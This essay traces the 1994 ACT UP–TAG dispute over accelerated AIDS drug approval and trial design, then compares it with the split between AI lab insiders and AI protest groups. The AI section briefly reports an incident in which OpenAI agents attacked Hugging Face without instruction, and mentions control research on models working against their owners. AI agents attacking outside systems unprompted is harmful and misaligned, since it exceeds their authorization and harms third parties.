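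The small trial could still detect a rise in T cells, because every patient has a count to measure while only a few patients die. Suppose the drug raised the average count by 30 cells, and individual patients' changes typically differed from the average by about 80 cells (the standard deviation). With 100 patients in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 22 cells, so the researchers would detect the effect but still not know whether the drug prolonged survival.

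Larger trials would not solve this problem if researchers still measured only T cells. In the Concorde trial of 1,749 patients, those who started AZT early had higher T-cell counts than those who waited, but after three years 92 percent of the early group and 93 percent of the late group were alive. A company relying on the T-cell counts would have called early treatment a success.

### The case for speed

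Delaney had a serious case against waiting, because people who expected to die within a year could not use trial results that took two. In Frontline's 2004 interview *Martin Delaney*, he argued that people with a life-threatening illness needed "a different rulebook" for experimental drugs. He accepted placebo trials for patients who had time to live, but thought that those near death should simply get the drug. He also admitted that early access made it harder to learn how well drugs worked, saying, "There's no free lunch here." He accepted that tradeoff in 1994, when he wanted protease inhibitors on sale as soon as possible even if nobody would really know how effective they were.

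Approval also mattered because insurers would pay for an approved drug. Before approval, patients could get saquinavir free only if Roche chose to provide it, and Roche had not yet opened a program to do so. Delaying approval would therefore have left patients dependent on Roche for access. Other defenders of the policy told the FDA that long trials cost too much for small companies, which might give up on AIDS. Delaney had argued since 1991 that trials that had to continue until patients died were becoming impossible anyway, because patients would drop out as soon as a newer treatment became available.

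Jeff Getty of ACT UP Golden Gate, a San Francisco group, told Thomas that there was "a space in my medicine cabinet" that he had expected a protease inhibitor to fill by November. Brenda Lein of Project Inform thought TAG had lost touch with patients like him. She answered treatment hotline calls from patients who wanted access, and she said that the East Coast activists had no such constituency. G'dali Braverman, also of ACT UP Golden Gate, described how co-optation might feel to an activist. He saw a danger that experienced activists would forget patients who needed something now and "start trying to think like a scientist."

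TAG replied that early access mostly helped people like its own members. Staley described himself as a gay white man with a personal physician, subscriptions to all the treatment newsletters and a history of buying drugs underground. In the Medicaid clinics of New York, Newark and Miami, he wrote, it was hard to find a patient on more than AZT, because doctors there wouldn't bother with unproven drugs. *A Report to the FDA Antiviral Drugs Advisory Committee* (Cox, Davidson and colleagues, 1994) argued that women and people of color would be offered the new drugs only when there was credible evidence of benefit.

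TAG, which had been accused of elitism, was now accusing its opponents of it. Lein could more credibly claim to have listened to patients, but people who phone a treatment hotline are already looking for new drugs, and Staley was worried about those who weren't. Staley's argument was less convincing about cost, because proof that a drug worked might persuade a clinic doctor to prescribe it, but someone would still have to pay for it.

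### The fax war

Roche helped spread the quarrel. According to Harrington, the company obtained the June letter and faxed it to scores of activist organizations. In mid-August the financial weekly Barron's asked in a front-page headline whether there were too many drugs for AIDS, and illustrated the story with a picture of Spencer Cox, a young TAG member with HIV. Cox had not said there were too many, but he did tell a reporter for Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*, "We were naive," and added that standards existed for a reason.

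Project Inform circulated a statement supporting accelerated approval and collected signatures from groups around the country. Such statements, along with calls to action and abuse, jammed the fax machines of the main treatment organizations. In mid-August someone passed around an unsigned circular at an ACT UP New York meeting that called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite," and it soon spread across the country. Because the circular was unsigned, it cannot fairly represent ACT UP's position, but Donald Kotler, a doctor who was at the meeting, called the feelings there the worst he had seen in years.

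Harrington later wrote that he could not recall anyone in TAG publicly attacking its critics' motives. But Cox, who had been provoked, had told Thomas that the people behind the circular were either "too dumb to discuss the issues" or making a conscious political move.

As Thomas noticed, TAG's opponents were now defending multinational drug companies. Roche benefited from their campaign, but this does not show that it controlled them. Delaney had wanted faster approval for years before saquinavir, for his own reasons. The same standard should apply to TAG, whose members had also drawn suspicion whenever their aims suited a company.

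### The hearing of September 1994

TAG's members had met with Kessler in July to make their case, and he took many notes. Cox suggested putting prominent warnings on the labels of drugs that had only accelerated approval and fining companies that broke their promises. Kessler doubted that the FDA had the authority to fine anyone, but the agency agreed to a public hearing.

More than forty activist groups spoke before the FDA's antiviral committee on September 12 and 13, an event that the Treatment Action Group's (TAG) chronology calls an "activist pie fight." Some groups, from the Midwest and the South, insisted that activists in New York and San Francisco did not speak for them. Harrington recalled two days of speakers vilifying TAG, which was clearly in the minority.

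By then TAG had softened its proposal, or at least explained it much better. Cox and colleagues said they firmly supported both accelerated approval and early access, but also wanted answers. They complained that nothing compelled companies to do the follow-up trials they had promised. TAG now asked for a public meeting on each company's plans before its main trials began, an early access program, and, by the time of approval, a trial under way that was likely to show whether the drug prolonged health or life. Rebecca Pringle Smith, one of the ACT UP women who had once struggled to get a meeting with federal officials, co-wrote the report, so the sides had shifted somewhat since 1992.

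Kessler assured the audience that accelerated approval would continue and promised companies clearer guidelines. Most of those present heard this as a defeat for TAG, although TAG had never asked him to abolish accelerated approval.

### What happened to saquinavir

Roche rejected the 18,000-patient trial but enlarged one of its two main trials from a planned 1,800 patients to about 3,300, partly in response to TAG. Harrington later wrote that Roche had doubled the size of its "trials," but the other trial shrank from 1,200 patients to about 900. In the summer of 1995, Roche also opened an early access program with room for 4,000 people. Demand for protease inhibitors far exceeded supply, and 18,500 people entered lotteries for about 3,600 places.

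TAG supported Roche's application for accelerated approval when the FDA's advisory committee considered it in November 1995. Harrington (1995), in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir*, found that the company had substantially met the conditions TAG had set a year earlier. TAG was willing to see saquinavir approved for use on its own, but the committee was not. In the same paper, Harrington urged Roche to set a price that public programs could afford, so TAG had not dropped the issue of price entirely. The FDA approved saquinavir in December for use with older drugs.

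Saquinavir was a disappointment, with only about 4 percent of each dose reaching the bloodstream. This problem had worried Harrington since 1992, when he sat on the ACTG committee that approved the trial. When he asked about the dose at a meeting, two senior researchers went into the hallway with Roche's representative, looked over some papers and came back to say it was fine. Harrington did not get the data, even though he had a vote on the committee.

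### Spencer Cox and the ritonavir trial

Abbott Laboratories ran a trial much closer to the one TAG wanted, though far smaller. The company gave 1,090 people with advanced AIDS either its protease inhibitor, ritonavir, or a placebo, let them take older drugs as well, and then counted illnesses and deaths. Harrington says TAG designed the study, and Cox, who had studied theater and taught himself trial design, usually gets the credit.

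After about six months, 4.8 percent of the patients on ritonavir had died, compared with 8.4 percent of those on the placebo, a reduction of 43 percent. If the groups were equal in size, about 26 people died on ritonavir and 46 on the placebo. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 16 deaths in a trial of this size, so the gap of 20 was good evidence that ritonavir kept people alive. Cox was in tears when Abbott presented the results on February 1, 1996.

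On February 29 he sat on the FDA committee that considered the drug, so he helped judge a trial he had helped design. That would have been unusual in most fields, but deaths are hard to misinterpret. The FDA gave ritonavir full approval the next day because Abbott had shown that patients taking it lived longer. Abbott therefore did not have to prove the benefit afterwards.

Cox began taking ritonavir around that time. By late September he had switched to another protease inhibitor, and the amount of virus in his blood was almost back to its starting level. Patients soon learned to guard against this rebound by starting several new drugs at once.

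### Who was right?

TAG was right that companies could find out quickly whether a drug saved lives. Ritonavir reached the market less than three months after saquinavir, with far better evidence behind it. Enough patients stayed in trials that tested survival, though Delaney had predicted they no longer would. Letting patients choose their other drugs probably helped.

TAG was wrong about how many patients this would take, because it underestimated the new drugs. Cox and colleagues had written that early results did not suggest any "home-run" among them. Planning for modest drugs was sensible after ddC, and a trial the size of Abbott's could easily have missed the benefit of a drug that prevented only a quarter of deaths. But TAG also misjudged Roche's smaller trial. In February 1995 Harrington thought it had little chance of showing a benefit and called its design "exceedingly naive." In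 1996 that trial showed that patients lived longer on saquinavir and ddC together.

Accelerated approval also worked better than TAG had feared. In March 1996 the FDA approved Merck's indinavir on laboratory markers alone, mainly T-cell counts and the newer measurements of virus in the blood. Within a year, a trial confirmed that a combination containing indinavir delayed illness and death. Delaney was right that a reliable marker could get an effective drug to patients sooner. But taxpayers largely paid for that trial, so it was not evidence that companies would run the follow-up trials they had promised without being pressed.

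The June letter could have caused deaths only if it delayed saquinavir's approval. Harrington later claimed that TAG's intervention was part of the reason the FDA did not approve the drug in 1994. Staley wrote at the time that the letter had proved unnecessary because the FDA had already told Roche it was applying too soon. Staley's account is more believable because it gives his own group less credit. If he was right, TAG deserves little praise or blame for the delay.

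The delay probably hurt some patients and helped others. People who died in 1995 could only have gained from earlier access, and the later survival results suggest that some of them would have lived longer. Earlier access could have harmed those who survived into 1996, because a weak dose of saquinavir could produce virus that was also resistant to the stronger drugs. In a later trial, patients who had taken saquinavir for about two years switched to indinavir, and the virus in their blood fell by only about three-quarters, compared with 99 percent or more in many people starting a protease inhibitor for the first time. The comparison is rough, since the patients who switched were also staying on older drugs that may have stopped working. Still, Harrington had reason to call the timing "fortuitous," although he and the other signers had not mentioned resistance in their letter.

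Delaney's objection to giving dying patients placebos remains the most troubling. About 20 more people died in Abbott's placebo group than would have died at the rate seen on ritonavir. Many in the group could not have had the drug anyway, because Abbott did not have enough for everyone who wanted it. But they were the kind of patients Delaney thought should simply get the drug, and their deaths provided part of the proof that helped everyone else.

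This episode is evidence against the charge that TAG had been captured, since TAG obstructed a company's plans and opposed the FDA's leaders, who were proud of accelerated approval. There is more truth in the argument that TAG had begun to think like a scientist, because statisticians had been giving the same warnings for years. But the ACTG 155 and Concorde trials gave any patient good reason to agree with the statisticians.

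TAG did worse on accountability. In 1992 Harrington had voted for ddC against his own judgment because other activists wanted it. After his former partner died of AIDS in early 1994, he no longer felt like going along with the majority. He conceded in 2001 that TAG had been wrong not to consult more widely before sending the letter. A group that had to win a vote at a Monday meeting would have been less likely to make that mistake, though it might never have sent the letter.

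US law has since moved toward TAG's position on follow-up trials. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 lets the FDA require that a company's confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval, much as TAG asked in September 1994. Companies must report on their progress about every six months, and neglecting a required trial now violates federal law. The act also gave the FDA a faster way to withdraw a drug when the company fails to do the trial or the trial fails to show a benefit.

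## Did the split weaken AIDS activism?

The split probably weakened ACT UP, but it was not the main reason for the group's decline. Attendance in New York collapsed within about a year of TAG's departure, but chapters in other cities, which had lost no members to TAG, shrank at about the same time.

### How far ACT UP shrank

According to Smith, New York meetings drew closer to one hundred people by early 1993. She thought they had once drawn thousands, but that seems too high, since the largest figure from anyone who ran or attended them is Barr's 900. Roth, a sociologist who had belonged to the Los Angeles chapter, gives figures for it in *Anti-AIDS Activism in the 1980s and 1990s*, a history of the chapter. POZ's *Final Chapters* (2001) counted who was left a decade later.

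| | At its height | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New York, weekly meeting | 300 to 700, perhaps 900 | About 100 in early 1993; 15 to 20 regulars in 2001 |
| Los Angeles, weekly meeting | 80 to 100, sometimes twice that | 3 members left in 1997, who voted to dissolve |
| Chapters worldwide | About 70 | About a dozen in 2001 |

The number of ACT UP chapters at the peak is uncertain. Roth cites an estimate of more than 100 in the United States alone. Deborah Gould, a sociologist who had been a member in Chicago, told Kinsman (2009) in *AIDS Activism and the Politics of Emotion* that there were more than 80 American groups and a few dozen abroad. She was counting all direct-action AIDS groups, some of which used other names.

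ACT UP in New York showed signs of trouble before the split. It could still draw a crowd, but it was less sure what to ask for. In early 1991, a year before TAG left, thousands of protesters filled Grand Central Station for a "Day of Desperation." Smith, who admired the protest, noted that it had no target and no concrete demands, and that the government had begun to grant fewer reforms.

Shepard (2013), in *AIDS Is Not History*, disputed that the movement had ended, noting that ACT UP New York was still meeting some fifteen years after the Chicago chapter closed. But a group of 15 or 20 people could not do what several hundred had done.

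### Deaths, despair and Clinton's election

AIDS was killing ACT UP's members in every city, so deaths explain a nationwide decline better than a quarrel in New York does. In their history of TAG, Walsh and Harrington list burnout and illness alongside infighting as ACT UP's troubles in 1992. But deaths had also brought people into the movement. Gould told Kinsman that almost 20,000 people had died by late 1986, and that their friends' grief and anger had brought in many of the first members.

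Gould thinks ACT UP changed because its members lost hope. The group had taught them to turn grief into anger, and it needed them to believe they could save lives. By the early 1990s, deaths were still increasing and the new drugs were failing. Members began to despair, but the group had no way to talk about it. Gould says a "scarcity mentality" then took hold, in which work for one group of patients seemed to take something away from the others. Her explanation fits the dates well, but it is hard to test because, by her own account, people mostly didn't voice these feelings.

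TAG's members despaired too. At an HIV research conference in February 2026, Peter Staley recalled the bad news of 1993 and said some activists had wondered whether their work was "all for naught." In *"Annus Horribilis" and The War on Science*, Staley (2026) says they carried on. It probably helped that TAG was small and had found money in the spring of 1993 to pay two people, whereas ACT UP needed hundreds of volunteers to keep turning up.

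Bill Clinton's election in November 1992 made it harder to find those volunteers. Gould said in Windy City Times' *Talking to Debbie Gould about the demise of ACT UP Chicago* (2001) that gay people, including many in ACT UP, saw Clinton as a savior and thought they no longer needed to be in the streets. The election cannot have started the decline, because the Los Angeles chapter's best period had ended by mid-1992. Clinton's election helped TAG, whose NIH reform became law within five months of his taking office.

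### "What does this have to do with AIDS?"

The disputes over race and sex began before the split. Members of color in New York had formed a Majority Action Committee, partly because they kept encountering racist views inside ACT UP, such as the idea that people of color were more likely to use drugs. In 1990 the committee complained about a protest against Woody Myers, a Black doctor nominated as the city's health commissioner. It thought that the opposition to Myers was legitimate, but that the protesters had antagonized Black and Latino communities by not consulting them first.

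As members grew more desperate, some began to respond to any mention of women or people of color by asking, "what does this have to do with AIDS?" Gould (2012), in *ACT UP, Racism, and the Question of How To Use History*, quotes the New York member Kendall Thomas, who remembered hearing the question even when the subject was women dying of HIV infections that the official definition of AIDS left out.

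David Barr, who was on the treatment side, said that many of the men with HIV were white and middle-class and had never before faced a system in which their deaths did not matter. When other members broadened the agenda, Barr thought, these men heard a threat to abandon them again and were really asking "what does this have to do with me?" Tim Miller of the Chicago chapter was more forgiving. He remembered men with HIV saying there was no time for prisoners or for women, but he attributed this to desperation and noted that "a lot of them died."

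Smith blamed both sides. In her account, the treatment activists saw the concerns of people of color as separate from those of gay white men, while the members who campaigned for women often would not work with organizations that served women of color. ACT UP also attacked Black and Latino service groups for taking government money, though many of those groups provided the only care their communities had. Many members of color left. This must have made the later losses harder to recover from, because the epidemic was growing fastest in communities where ACT UP now had few allies.

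Still, ACT UP had lived with these disputes while it was growing. Keith Cylar, a Black member, told Spin in 1990 that ACT UP was a racist organization, as racist as any other, and that he had no problem fighting alongside its white members. He wanted people to say exactly what someone had done wrong and how to correct it, and he thought ACT UP was improving. The disputes became destructive when members stopped believing there was enough time and energy for everyone.

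### San Francisco, Chicago and Portland

San Francisco's chapter split more than a year before New York's. It gained many new members after the AIDS conference of June 1990 and then, in Epstein's words, "rapidly exploded." Members openly fought over the consensus rule, which let one objector block a decision, but the underlying disagreement was the same as in New York. One side, mostly gay white men with HIV, wanted to concentrate on getting drugs to patients, while the other also wanted to confront the inequalities of American health care. The first side left and founded ACT UP/Golden Gate.

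Like TAG, Golden Gate worked on federal trials and drug companies and took a small donation from Burroughs Wellcome. But it kept the ACT UP name, and in 1994 some of its members were among TAG's angriest opponents over faster drug approval. In about 1999 it renamed itself Survive AIDS. By 2001 the medical establishment saw it as rather buttoned-down, according to POZ, and a source at a local gay newspaper joked that its members hadn't been "acting up" for quite some time.

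ACT UP/Golden Gate changed its name because a new group that denied HIV causes AIDS had taken over the name of ACT UP/San Francisco, the other half of the split, after that chapter faded. The founders of the early ACT UP chapters had deliberately left the name unprotected so that anyone could start a chapter. The new group ran a marijuana club that took in $1.6 million a year. Its members attacked Martin Delaney of Project Inform, throwing pills, and he obtained a restraining order.

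POZ attributes the takeover to newcomers who seized a decaying chapter, not to the activists of 1990, so it would be unfair to treat it as the natural end of outsider activism. The split may have made the takeover easier, since most people who followed the research had gone to Golden Gate, and members interested in alternative treatments had stayed. But any weak chapter that was open to newcomers was vulnerable. In 2000, another set of newcomers took over the Atlanta chapter and turned it toward animal rights.

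Epstein writes that similar splits soon followed in Chicago and Portland. But Gould, who was in the Chicago chapter, told Windy City Times, "I wouldn't say that ACT UP Chicago ever split." She remembered that Danny Sotomayor left in August 1990 to form a small group of his own, and that another man with AIDS, who thought the chapter had gotten off the subject, started a rival chapter open only to people with HIV. Nobody else left with him, as far as she could recall, and the two chapters reconnected after he died.

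The chapter disbanded anyway. At its last meeting, in January 1995, the members voted to close the post office box, the voicemail and the bank account, which was losing money to fees. Two new men attended, eager to get involved. It is unclear what became of the Portland chapter.

Chicago is the most useful of these cases because it shows that a chapter could collapse without a walkout. Otherwise the comparison can't show much, because it covers only a few chapters of very different sizes, all of which faced the same deaths and failed drugs. Bitter quarrels could also cause both a split and a decline, so a chapter that shrank after a split may have shrunk for another reason. Some chapters also lasted, such as Philadelphia's, which POZ called "robust" in 2001.

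### What New York lost

The departure of 12 to 20 people barely reduced attendance at ACT UP in New York, but they took most of the group's knowledge of drug research with them. They had also negotiated with drug companies, which had worked in combination with protest. In 1989 Burroughs Wellcome, fearing a protest, gave Staley and Harrington what Schneps Media calls red-carpet treatment. The talks failed, protests followed, and the company cut the price of AZT. Without the negotiators, ACT UP had fewer people who could tell it what to demand.

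TAG also lost ACT UP's protesters, though not immediately. The two groups still cooperated for a while, and the Treatment Action Group chronology records that they disrupted a Roche meeting in January 1993. A few years later, Larry Kramer asked Harrington on the telephone, "But where are the soldiers?" and Harrington didn't know where he would have sent them.

Schulman thinks the largest loss was political. She told Cohen, in *Lessons From a New History of ACT UP*, that the group fell apart just when it should have become a health care movement. Effective drugs arrived in 1996, but many people still could not get them. She may be right, but little evidence suggests that a united ACT UP would have succeeded. Jim Eigo's study group on universal health care had made no progress before the split. Schulman herself said that unions and much of the left had long refused to work with gay people,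 and concedes in her book that nobody knows what ACT UP might have become if it had healed.

### The new definition of AIDS

The outsiders won their most important victory after TAG had left. On January 1, 1993, the CDC's new definition of AIDS took effect. Under the old one, a person with HIV had AIDS only after developing one of 23 conditions. The CDC kept those and added three more, as Castro, Ward and colleagues, in *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection and Expanded Surveillance Case Definition*, set out:

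- invasive cervical cancer
- tuberculosis of the lungs
- recurrent pneumonia, meaning two or more episodes within a year

It also counted anyone with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microliter of blood, or whose CD4 cells made up less than 14 percent of their lymphocytes, even if they had never been ill.

Only the cancer was specific to women, but HIV also made tuberculosis and pneumonia much more common among people who injected drugs, another group that the old list had served badly. The women did not get everything they wanted. The CDC classed pelvic inflammatory disease, persistent vaginal yeast infections and cervical dysplasia (abnormal cells that can turn into cancer) as symptoms of HIV infection, not as AIDS. One study had found dysplasia in about 22 percent of 310 women with HIV, ten times the rate at family planning clinics. The CDC replied that dysplasia was common and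 often never became cancer. A woman with any of these conditions still needed a low CD4 count or a listed illness to be diagnosed with AIDS.

Under the expanded definition, health departments reported 103,500 AIDS cases among adults and adolescents in 1993, up 111 percent from 49,016 in 1992, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*. The agency had expected 50,000 to 60,000 cases under the old definition and about 75 percent more under the new one, or roughly 88,000 to 105,000. Much of the increase came from a backlog of people whose CD4 counts had fallen earlier. Reports then dropped from 88,075 in the first nine months of 1993 to 63,101 in the same months of 1994.

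ACT UP can't take credit for the whole increase. The CDC expected most of it to come from the CD4 rule, which it had its own medical reasons to adopt. Doctors already used CD4 counts to decide on treatment, and better preventive drugs were delaying the illnesses the agency had used to identify AIDS. Smith also overestimated the effect of the change, claiming it would bring in hundreds of thousands of people, primarily women. The CDC estimated that 120,000 to 190,000 Americans of both sexes had a low count without a listed illness, and not all of them knew they were infected.

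The change also did less for benefits than the campaign's admirers suggest. Castro and colleagues wrote that it did not alter Social Security's criteria for disability claims, so federal benefits required a separate decision. It could help more directly where a local agency based eligibility on the diagnosis, as New York's Division of AIDS Services did.

Even so, this was a large achievement for people whom officials had barely agreed to meet. The CDC had published its first proposal in November 1991, so the campaign was well advanced by the time of the split, but ACT UP finished it without the treatment activists. Their departure probably did the campaign little harm, because the women had never benefited much from the treatment activists' contacts. Schulman told Cohen that the women's leaders had died by the time the women won.

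Later in 1992, after the split, ACT UP members took the ashes of people who had died of AIDS to the White House and emptied them there. Schulman said that members had carried cardboard gravestones in earlier protests and that it hadn't worked. The group also campaigned for Haitian refugees with HIV whom the government was holding at Guantánamo Bay.

### Whose history?

The best-known accounts of ACT UP disagree about who deserves credit for its achievements, and so about what the split meant. In a review of Schulman's *Let the Record Show*, Nino Testa complains that David France's Oscar-nominated documentary *How to Survive a Plague* (2012) makes the movement look like the work of a few heroic individuals, whereas Schulman presents it as a collective achievement. Leaving ACT UP was a sensible way for the treatment activists to continue their work if they were mainly responsible for the movement's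 success, but not if that success depended on a broad coalition that they broke up and could not replace.

Schulman is less partisan than this contrast suggests. She writes that she "never took a side." She also doubts that ACT UP would have made such progress on treatment with different people in front, since officials and executives gave access to men who resembled them. But she told Cohen it would be wrong to think nobody else could win. Women and drug users also won, using other methods because they lacked that access. The definition campaign supports both points, since the women succeeded but took four years to do so.

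Epstein puts more weight on the gap in knowledge between the treatment activists and everyone else. This gap explains why the break in New York separated people who could follow an ACTG meeting from those who could not. It doesn't explain the end of the Chicago chapter, which most members never left. Gould's account explains Chicago better, because despair could wear down a chapter with or without experts. She does not think the outcome was inevitable, and suggests that members might have held together if they had talked about their fear of betrayal instead of shaming one another.

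Roth objects to judging the whole movement by New York. The Los Angeles chapter spent much of its effort pressing the county to provide hospital care for people with AIDS, and a history centered on TAG's departure covers little of that work.

### Harrington's farewell and the return to protest

In his London speech of the later 1990s, Harrington defended the ACTG 076 and ACTG 175 trials and criticized ACT UP. TAG published extracts under the headline *Former ACT UP/NY Scientific Wunderkind Denounces Movement As "Messianic Utopianism"*. He compared ACT UP to a religion, with Kramer as its prophet and people with AIDS as its saints and martyrs. He likened getting arrested to baptism, and the Monday meeting to a congregation of the "elect" reciting its creed. In his account, even an enemy could be redeemed by converting, as Fauci was when Kramer began to call him a hero instead of a murderer.

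The speech is less of an attack than the headline suggests. Harrington said "we" throughout, and his own committee had shared the faith he described, that a cure was just around the corner, as strongly as anyone. His complaint about protest was practical, that reporters and drug companies had come to expect demonstrations and were bored by them. "ACT UP had its time," he concluded, and now activists needed new kinds of groups.

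He later returned to protest. During the 2012 AIDS conference in Washington, police arrested him at a march on the White House. In the police van, he and Charles King, who ran the AIDS housing organization Housing Works, came up with a plan to end the epidemic in New York State. The state and the city later adopted it, Walsh and Harrington write.

In February 2025 TAG condemned the federal government after the new Trump administration fired about 5,200 people at the health agencies, moved to cut billions of dollars a year from the overhead payments that support university research, and dismantled the foreign aid agency USAID. TAG said it was "disgusted and appalled." It complained, among other things, that guidelines on including more kinds of people in research had disappeared from the Office of AIDS Research, which it had fought Fauci to strengthen.

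A year later, Staley urged scientists in his conference speech to resist openly. He praised street protests, lawsuits and public resignations, and warned that keeping quiet would make things worse. He also praised Defend Public Health, a group his former TAG colleague Gregg Gonsalves had launched to oppose the administration's health policies. By then, Staley said, both parties in Congress had joined in rejecting the deepest cuts to science, and Congress had raised the NIH's budget.

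TAG's founders were clearly still willing to fight a government, but they were now defending the NIH, which they had marched against in 1990. Staley had served on the committee that looked for Fauci's successor, and he asked the audience to applaud officials who had been forced out. "We became more like you," he told the scientists. "Science became our shared religion." Maxine Wolfe might have taken that as an admission of co-optation, though Staley was defending research he had spent his years in ACT UP demanding.

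## Who are the insiders and the protesters in AI safety, and what do they accuse each other of?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or lose control of them. The field has a dispute much like ACT UP's. Some of its members work at frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models, or depend on those labs for access or money. Others protest outside the labs' offices and want them to stop building these models.

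The two camps hold similar views of the danger but disagree about what people who hold those views should do. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he said that the developers of advanced AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

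### The insiders

Safety staff at the labs test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave well and study what goes on inside them. They rely on outside researchers to check some of this work. METR, a nonprofit, measures models' abilities and investigates incidents. Redwood Research develops ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its owners. Epoch AI tracks the industry's progress and builds tests of what models can do.

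These outside groups need the labs' cooperation because each lab decides who may study its models before release. METR has said that it accepts free access and computing credits but no payment for its evaluations. A lab therefore has no fee to withhold from METR, but it could still deny METR access.

The money is harder to separate from the labs. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Redwood had investigated an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to. Stan wrote that a possible $40 billion a year in further funding depended on two stock market listings.

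In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) named lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation as large sources of safety money. He suspected that two other major donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also had much of their wealth in AI. Both were early investors in Anthropic. A safety group can therefore refuse all lab money and still lose much of its income if the labs' value collapses. One commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI had stalled.

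### PauseAI, StopAI and the newer groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It wants an international agreement to halt the training of more powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and can control them democratically. It also thinks each lab should stop even if the others don't. Its members lobby politicians and hold lawful demonstrations.

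StopAI, which began in San Francisco in 2024, wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses humans, and its members are willing to break the law peacefully to get it. The protesters are divided mainly over whether to break the law. PauseAI keeps its protests legal, which lets it recruit people who can't risk arrest and makes it easier for politicians to meet with it. StopAI's members think the danger is too urgent for permitted rallies, so they have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices.

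One protester, Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail in August 2026 for locking OpenAI's doors during a protest. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI. She was 69 and was sentenced to 14 days, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Wilkins's *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026) reported that police removed 13 students that same month after they had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours.

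The best-known protests before these were the hunger strikes of September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, a founder of StopAI, sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month without eating and demanded that the company stop building frontier AI. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi asked for much less. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major labs did too.

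Trazzi's demand was clever because it answered the labs' usual excuse, that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a competitor. A lab that agreed would have had to stop only if its rivals did too. None of the strikers got what he asked for at the time. A year later Hassabis backed Amodei's call to slow down, but there is no evidence that the strike persuaded him.

On November 21, 2026, PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally for a moratorium, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Two weeks later, hundreds marched through London with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

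The movement has also spread well beyond people who fear extinction. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026 and organized a "Freeze AI" walkout that October. Activists rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses, but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). One sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers." Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race, a group focused on the labs, among its partners. A coalition like this could put far more pressure on Congress than PauseAI can alone, but its members might accept a deal on jobs or water that did nothing about the risk of losing control of AI.

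These groups have little money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argued that public advocacy was perhaps the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency. Vael Gates had an interest in saying so, having founded Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partner groups. But the claim is plausible, because donors whose fortunes are in AI companies have a reason to prefer research to a campaign that would shut those companies down.

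### What the protesters say about the insiders

The protesters and other critics of the labs say that safety staff make the companies look responsible, that pay and shares distort their judgment, and that the staff keep quiet to preserve their access.

Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the research program AI Safety Camp and a longtime opponent of the labs, made the complaint about respectability in a 2025 essay, *Anthropic's Leading Researchers Acted as Moderate Accelerationists*. He argued that Anthropic's founders had sped up the AI race while still at OpenAI, and that safety-minded people then helped build another competitor by trusting and supporting the new company because it promised to be careful.

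Trent goes further and treats the warnings themselves as advertising. He says the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat," meaning a barrier to competitors. The experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press were more measured. They said OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

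Trent's theory explains why a company might exaggerate the danger, but not why Coxon quit. It also fits poorly with Hubinger's estimate, since most businesses would not want a senior employee to say their product had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. The milder complaint is stronger, because a company can sincerely fear its technology and also profit from looking like the safest seller.

Some evidence suggests that safety work and ordinary product improvement are hard to tell apart. Richard Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on common safety tests with their general ability. Many safety scores rose as the models became more capable, so a lab could report progress on safety when it had only built a stronger model. This doesn't apply to all safety research, and Ren and colleagues wanted the work to continue with better tests.

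In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. The company has since gone public. Employees who own its shares now stand to lose money if it stops building more powerful models, and they can see the share price every day. This doesn't make their judgments wrong, but outsiders have good reason not to rely on them alone.

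### FrontierMath

Some well-documented cases support the complaint that insiders keep quiet in return for access. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2 percent. Epoch had not publicly disclosed OpenAI's funding until that day, when it updated its paper to thank the company for its support.

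OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, including the solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known this. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six major contributors told her they hadn't known about OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had. A contractor's complaint on the forum LessWrong drew wide attention to the matter in January 2025.

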